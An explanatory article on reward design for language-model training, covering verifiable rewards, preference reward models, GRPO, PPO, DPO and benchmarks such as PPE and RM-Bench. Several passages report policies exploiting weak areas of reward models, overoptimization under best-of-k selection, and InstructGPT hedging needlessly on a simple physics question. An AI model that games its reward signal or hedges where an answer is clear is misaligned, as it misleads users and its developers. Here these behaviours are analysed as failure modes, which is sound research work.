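# Rewarding language models for correct answers and for preferred answers

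## What a reward is and how language models use it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing text, then usually train it on good sample answers. In the next stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each answer a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards.

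For several years, the reward mostly came from a model that developers had fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the fitted model with a check of whether the answer is correct. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025, as the first models to use RLVR successfully. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method. Developers commonly use both RLHF and RLVR on the same model.

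### Prompt, response, policy and reward

The prompt, $x$, is the text that the model receives. The response, $y$, is everything the model writes back, including any reasoning before the final answer. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in a given state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action.

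The reward, $r(x, y)$, is a single number for a response to a prompt. Two of Lambert's examples show different ways to compute it. One prompt asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A short program finds the final answer in the response and returns 1 if it matches 77 and 0 if it does not. The program ignores the reasoning that led to the answer. The other prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. There is no stored answer to compare with, and a good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and useful, so developers usually train a reward model, a network that reads the prompt and the response and outputs a number. A program can also check code, even though many different solutions can be correct. It runs the submitted function on known inputs and returns 1 if every test passes. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

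### The training objective

Training looks for a policy with a high average reward that stays close to the model it started from. In symbols, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts drawn from the dataset $D$. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training, by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. This average is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely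 write. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem on a quarter of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 2$ the best policy solves it about 35% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$ about 71%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. Two right responses keep the same odds against each other as before, since the formula multiplies both by the same factor. A response to which the reference model gives no probability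 at all stays at zero whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Training only approaches the solution, by sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the policy might settle on a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters less when a program computes the reward, because comparing an answer with 77 works equally well on unfamiliar text. Much recent work on mathematics therefore drops the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it while scoring answers with a rule-based verifier, and *Harder Is Better* (2026) cites two earlier groups that removed it. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*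 (2025), the company's account of that model, $\beta$ was 0.001 and the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

### GRPO: scoring a response against its neighbours

The objective doesn't specify how to change the network's weights. Because a response is a string of discrete tokens, the reward can't be differentiated directly with respect to those weights. Reinforcement-learning algorithms instead sample responses and make the ones that did better than expected more probable. The difference between a response's reward and the expected reward is called the advantage.

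Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, gets its advantages from a comparison within a group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced the method. For each prompt the policy writes $G$ responses, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If a weak model answers the prime-number prompt eight times and reaches the correct answer, 77, twice, the eight rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the update makes all the tokens in the two correct responses more likely, including those in unsound steps, and all the tokens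 in the other six less likely.

A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer of the responses are correct. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If seven had been correct, each would have received about +0.38, and the incorrect one about −2.65.

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula alone would divide zero by zero, but *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the prompt, despite the computing used to generate eight responses. The same happens when all eight are right.

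A trained reward model rarely produces such ties, because its scores are real numbers and almost always differ slightly. These small differences are not always useful. If the model gave two of the eight responses 0.51 and the other six 0.50, the advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58, as in the group with two right answers. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so noise in the reward model can change the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

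GRPO needs only numerical rewards to compare, so it can work without the checkers it was later used with. *DeepSeekMath* ran it with a trained reward model on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These figures are modest by present standards.

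### PPO, DPO and best-of-n

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older algorithm, and the early large RLHF systems relied on it. It limits how far each update can go. For every token, PPO takes the ratio between the token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping, which removes any gain from pushing the ratio further outside a band from $1 - \epsilon$ to $1 + \epsilon$. GRPO uses the same clipping but calculates the advantage differently. PPO calculates it using a value model, a second network that predicts, from a partly written response, how much reward is still to come.

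The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to the memory and computing that training needs. Its task is also hard. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a long piece of reasoning may later contradict its beginning, which makes the final reward difficult to predict from the first half. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one parameter of PPO's advantage calculation was left at a common default, but came close after tuning. This supports GRPO as the choice that needs less memory, computing and tuning, but doesn't show that a well-tuned PPO learns less.

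Direct preference optimization, DPO, needs no value model, no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It works on a fixed set of pairs, each with a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues obtained this loss by solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward. The uncomputable $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley–Terry model, the standard link between rewards and choices, uses only that difference. Each update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, with most weight on the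 pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

In best-of-n, the model generates $n$ responses, a reward model or checker scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy stays the same, but each answer takes more compute because $n$ responses must be generated and scored. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a trained scoring model ranked first.

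### What the label means and how the score is computed

None of these methods depends on where the reward comes from. Rewards differ in two ways. The first is what a high score is supposed to mean, either that people would prefer the response or that the response is correct. The second is what does the scoring, either a program with fixed rules or a trained model. Either kind of scorer can be used with either meaning, but discussions of rewards tend to combine the two distinctions by contrasting learned models of human taste with programs that check answers.

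| | A program computes the score | A trained model computes the score |
|---|---|---|
| **A high score means "preferred"** | Language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1*: the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language | Helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse responses |
| **A high score means "correct"** | Matching a final answer with a known one; running tests on code | The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on solutions with the label right or wrong |

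The top left cell is the least familiar, but DeepSeek used this kind of reward to train R1. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, could reach correct answers, but it tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added a reward based on the share of words in the target language, using a formula that was not fitted to people's choices. This reward slightly lowered the model's measured performance, but DeepSeek kept it because readers prefer reasoning in one language.

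The bottom right cell causes more confusion. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on GSM8K's problems for two passes through the data, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labeled a solution "correct" if its final answer matched the known one. They then trained a second language model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. Using the verifier to choose among 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The verifier is a reward model, a network with learned weights that can be wrong about a solution it has not seen. Its score estimates whether a solution is correct, not how much people would like it, and nobody was asked which of two solutions they preferred. The labels were imperfect because a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning still counted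 as correct.

The mathematical form of the training also doesn't determine whether a reward model scores correctness or preference. A preference reward model usually learns from pairs of responses, while a model like Cobbe's learns from single solutions, each with its own label. But some researchers have paired right solutions with wrong ones and trained on the pairs using the usual method for preferences. Lambert classes the result with ordinary preference models because the loss function is the same. Its score still represents correctness, as a verifier's does, because the better response in each pair is the correct one.

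A model can also judge correctness without being trained on right and wrong solutions. While preparing data for R1, DeepSeek gave its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked it whether the response was correct. Such a model-based verifier can correctly judge answers that a string comparison would misjudge, but it can also make mistakes, as any language model can. Programs that check answers make mistakes too, such as rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format.

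Preference and correctness overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues reproduce a case from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of model responses. Asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and a current source is worth checking. The person preferred the second response, which was correct but also longer and more careful, and the label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice. A reward model that learns from many such choices will learn to reward some mixture of them. DeepSeek's helpfulness labels, which DeepSeek-V3 produced in place of people, combine correctness with other qualities by design. DeepSeek instructed the model to work out its own answer first and correct mistakes, then consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise.

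## Fitting a reward model to preferences

Developers began fitting reward models to people's choices because many tasks have no answer key. Nobody can write a program that reliably scores a summary or a robot's backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents this way in 2017, then used the method to train language models to write summaries in 2020 and to follow general instructions in 2022.

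### From backflips to instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that only approximates the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations don't always help, because a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move. Having a person score everything the robot does would take too much time, since reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience.

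They therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the choices, and the agent trained with the network's output as its reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true rewards. With 900, which took less than an hour to collect, one robot learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.

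Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even when a program that knew the true reward replaced the person, training the reward model to predict comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks than training it to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

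ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summary quality, counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and earlier studies had found that it tracked human judgement poorly. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a different fault, because the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy on it with PPO. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated references.

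In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to prompts from OpenAI's customers to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. A single reward model, trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, scored the responses to all of them. For most of these prompts, nobody could have given a checker a stored answer or a set of tests. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT had also learned from sample answers written by labelers, so the reward model accounts for only part of the improvement.

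### An early alternative: labels of right and wrong

Five months before the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI published the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, which are reward models trained on whether solutions to math problems were correct. John Schulman and Jacob Hilton co-wrote both papers. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on verifiers, calls this kind of model an outcome-supervised reward model because its training labels depend only on the outcome of a solution.

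Labels of this kind take little work to produce once the answers exist. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so sampling 100 solutions to each gave roughly 750,000 labeled solutions without anyone having to read them. The loss treats each solution separately. If the verifier gives a solution probability $p$ of being right, the loss is $-\log p$ when the solution is right and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is wrong. A score of 0.9 therefore estimates a 90% chance that the solution is right, and a developer can compare it with a score on a different problem.

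With few training problems, the verifiers gave no benefit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the correct answers before learning what sound reasoning looks like. Scoring after every token eventually worked better than scoring only the finished solution, which soon led to overfitting. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested that the verifiers often relied on rough cues. Accuracy rose as the researchers sampled up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

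Preference models became standard for chat assistants because verifiers needed problems with known answers, and customers mostly asked for other things. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

### From choices to scores

To build a preference reward model, developers collect prompts and at least two responses to each. Stiennon and colleagues took responses from the current policy, the model it started from, human-written references and several other models. A person then chooses between the responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once, which saves reading because ranking four yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

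The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. Developers remove its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and add one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To fit that number to choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also relies on. The model comes from 1952 work on paired comparisons and supposes that each response has a positive strength $s$, and that a rater picks a response with probability equal to its share of the total strength:

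$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}.$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. Writing each strength as $s = e^{r}$, which keeps it positive for any score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If one response scores 3 and another 2, the formula predicts that raters will choose the first 73% of the time. If the scores are 4 and 2, it predicts 88%. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies both strengths by $e^{10}$, which cancels, so 14 and 12 also give 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

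Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of many probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, as in DPO.

| Score gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored response | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
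|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected response. That probability is 0.12 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, and 0.88 when it scores it 2 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong, including pairs that a rater labeled carelessly. To limit the damage from careless labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Predictions then stay between 5% and 95%, so the loss on a single label can't exceed about 3.0.

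A chess player meets many opponents, but a response usually appears in only a few comparisons, all with other responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, ask why a model made for matching game players should work on such sparse data. Part of the answer is that the network scores every response with the same weights. Liu and colleagues write the score as $\eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the language model's representation of the text, a list of numbers (4,096 in a LLaMA 7B model), and $\eta$ is a set of weights. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' representations. A choice between two poems changes weights that also score emails and recipes, so the model can score a response that nobody has compared with another.

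A reward model can easily overfit. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so a large network can lower it by memorizing pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response from a ranking appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also let them run each response through the network only once.

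### What the fitted scores mean

A preference score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own sample answers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries, but this is only a convention. The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it would not change if a different constant were added to all the scores for each prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, and no threshold separates good responses from bad ones. GRPO is unaffected by such constants because it subtracts the mean score of responses to the same prompt. But a developer can't tell from the scores of eight responses whether any of them is good enough to show a user. As Lambert points out, the chosen response in a pair is often only better than the other one,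 and both may be wrong.

The scores also merge the views of different raters. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one. The loss is lowest when the short answer scores about 0.41 higher, since $\sigma(0.41)$ is 0.6. It would be lowest at the same gap if every rater were undecided and picked the short answer 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. Training can then make the policy almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. If the reference model writes the two answers equally often, the best policy with a KL coefficient of 1 keeps the 60–40 split. With a coefficient of 0.1, it writes the short answer about 58 times as often as the long one.

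People often disagree about which output is better. Pairs of InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time, as did pairs of OpenAI's own researchers in the summarization project. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labeled by only one contractor each, which saved money but left no direct record of where contractors disagreed. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of the labelers, the models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people, although OpenAI had recruited and instructed all of the labelers. The InstructGPT paper warns that the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

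Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that all annotators share one underlying reward. They describe models that relax this assumption, including one that multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor for each rater, so that careless raters' choices count for less. This accounts for error but not for real differences in taste, which need separate scores for different people or groups. Even a single rater may not fit the formula. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, the best-fitting model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Lambert notes that preferences can be circular in this way when the choice is complex, and that they change with time and framing.

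The loss is computed only from the texts and the raters' choices, with no term for truth. Correctness can raise a score only if raters notice it and choose answers because of it, which depends partly on their instructions. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. Even with helpfulness put first in training, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the input. People's choices evidently carried a good deal of information about accuracy.

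A reward model can also learn preferences that its designers did not intend. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors that might matter, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers favoured hedged answers because they had been instructed to reward humility about uncertain claims, and that the reward model learned this preference. Labelers' preferences for long or flattering answers can affect the scores in the same way.

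### Models as judges

The formula works equally well whether a person or a language model makes the choice, and the language model is much faster and cheaper. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced one of the most widely used sets of AI-labelled preferences. According to *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference data, the set contains 63,967 prompts from six sources. For each prompt, *UltraFeedback* drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. GPT-4 then scored the responses, about 256,000 in all, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own responses.

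These scores rate single responses, but the Bradley–Terry loss requires pairs. In the common version of the dataset, the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. This discards the size of the difference between their scores. If the four scores were 9, 8.5, 7 and 3, the response scoring 9 could be paired with the one scoring 8.5 or the one scoring 3, and the loss would treat both pairs the same way.

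A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human preferences better than earlier open reward models, by more than 6 percentage points on average. That is good evidence that GPT-4's judgements are a useful substitute for people's. It doesn't show that the two are equivalent, because the earlier models were trained on different prompts and responses, and nobody collected human labels for the same pairs of responses.

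*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses 19,579 of the dataset's entries to test ways of selecting training pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) takes the dataset's prompts but samples two new responses to each from the policy being trained. PairRM, a model built to compare responses, picks the better one. To make the comparison with the original pairs fair, the researchers also had PairRM relabel those, which another model had judged, so no person judged either set.

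DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model for R1 with more safeguards. It asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare two responses to each query four times, placing them in random order each time because language models can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek then averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model could not succeed by preferring longer text. The judgements covered only the final answer shown to the user, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek trained the reward model for a single pass over the resulting 66,000 pairs, which contained no reasoning questions.

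Dropping close pairs removes many labels that are little better than random. But it also gives the reward model less training on small differences, which may be the only differences between a group of responses from one policy to one prompt.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a second reward model, for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Like the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, this model learns to judge each response on its own. If every response to a prompt is unsafe, it can give all of them a low score, which a model fitted to pairs is not trained to do.

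Developers can also build pairs without a judge. Lambert describes a method for prompts that include a constraint a program can check, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, then stores both responses under the full prompt, with the first as the chosen response. As with pairs of right and wrong math solutions, the reward model's scores then reflect the rule that produced the pairs.

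Human comparisons remain expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and expects developers to discard much of the early data. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred before training. Developers also want comparisons between responses from their own recent models, because models differ in how they write. Older data therefore loses value as the policy changes.

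Such costs lead many new teams to skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Lambert writes in the Manning edition of his book that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. He writes that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, but that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest ones is unknown. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. The largest recent public sets of human preferences come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

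## Testing whether a preference reward model picks correct answers

A preference reward model learns about correctness only through its raters' choices, so developers have to measure how well its scores track correctness. The usual test starts with questions that have known answers. A language model writes several responses to each question, a checker labels them right or wrong, and the tester pairs a right response with a wrong one. The reward model's accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the right response gets the higher score:

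$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x_i, y_i^{\text{right}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{wrong}}) \,\big].$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives about 50%. The test compares scores only within the same prompt, since preference scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts.

The correct and incorrect responses in a test pair should come from the same language model. If a strong model wrote the correct ones and a weak model the incorrect ones, a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark, collected chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Reward models have since come close to the maximum score on it, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

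### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the same reward models on human preference and on correctness. The preference half of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

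The correctness half uses five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge), GPQA (difficult science questions), MATH, MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models each wrote 32 responses to each of up to 500 prompts per benchmark, and checkers marked every response right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning. They kept 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses and drew five pairs of responses for each prompt.

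| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Accuracy on correctness (mean) | Accuracy on code | Arena score of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 69% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 65% | 62% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62% | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59% | 64% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
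| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 56% | 59% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61% | 63% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59% | 61% | 49% | 1172 |
| Baseline that favours longer responses | 60% | 46% | 31% | – |

The best reward model picked the right answer in 69% of pairs, ranging from 79% on MATH to 59% on GPQA. On code, several reward models did little better than guessing, and two did worse. One of those two, Nemotron, was by far the largest, with 340 billion parameters.

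The baseline in the last row, which picks the longer response, matched human votes more often than three of the nine reward models did. But it picked the right program in only 31% of code pairs, so the longer program was usually wrong. A reward model that learns to favour length from human choices will therefore get better at predicting votes but worse at picking correct programs.

Pairs don't show what happens when a reward model has to choose among many responses, where a single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to cause a mistake. For this, Frick and colleagues plotted best-of-k curves. Let $S_K$ be a random sample of $K$ responses and let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The curve shows

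$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_K} r(x,y)\big) \,\big]$$

for each $K$ from 1 to 32, which is the chance that the top-scoring response is right. With a perfect scorer the curve can only rise, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a right answer. With a reward model it can fall, as accuracy did when the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues chose among more than about 400 solutions. On responses written by Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 56.5% across the five benchmarks at its best values of $K$, but only 46.2% at $K = 32$. Athene-RM-70B lost much less, falling from 63.3% to 60.5%. Such a decline is a form of overoptimization, in which selecting harder for a learned score makes the results worse.

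### From test scores to trained policies

Frick and colleagues studied whether a reward model that does well on a test also produces a better policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of the nine reward models to build a separate set of DPO pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. DPO training on these sets produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to build their pairs.

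Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178. The best policy scored 38 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four policies scored slightly below the unmodified model, but within the margin of error.

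Accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores better than accuracy on correctness did. Among the correctness benchmarks, MATH was the best predictor. A reward model's results in its weakest categories of human preference predicted the scores better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

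The outcome in this experiment was human preference. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, and so did 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, so a reward model that had learned what Arena users like would do well on both sets of votes. The experiment is good evidence about which test to use when the goal is to win such votes. It doesn't show that accuracy at picking correct answers is a poor guide to how often a policy will be right, because the votes record which answer a user liked.

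Nine reward models are also too few to separate the two predictors with much confidence. In the table, the overall human preference scores correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.7, and the overall correctness scores at about 0.6. Without Athene-RM-70B, the correlations fall to about 0.5 and 0.3.

Frick and colleagues also recalculated the Arena scores with style control, which adds length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) to the Bradley–Terry model as separate influences on each vote. The correlations with accuracy on human preferences fell slightly, while those with accuracy on correctness didn't change. Some of the preference test's advantage therefore came from style. But the best policy's lead over the untrained model shrank only from 38 points to 32, so most of its gain didn't come from length or formatting.

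### Style, difficulty and more than two answers

Style control adjusts for style after people have voted, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies the style of the responses. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong response. Each has a version in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "normal" when both responses have the same style, "easy" when the right response is more elaborate, and "hard" when the wrong response is more elaborate.

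One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

Of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in math and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it chose the wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time. Training a policy on rewards from such a model could make the policy less accurate. Even when style was held equal, the reward model got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, so removing style bias would not have eliminated its errors.

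Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness separately from verbosity, but in math and code its correctness scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. The scores differed clearly only in safety, where one response refused a harmful request and the other complied.

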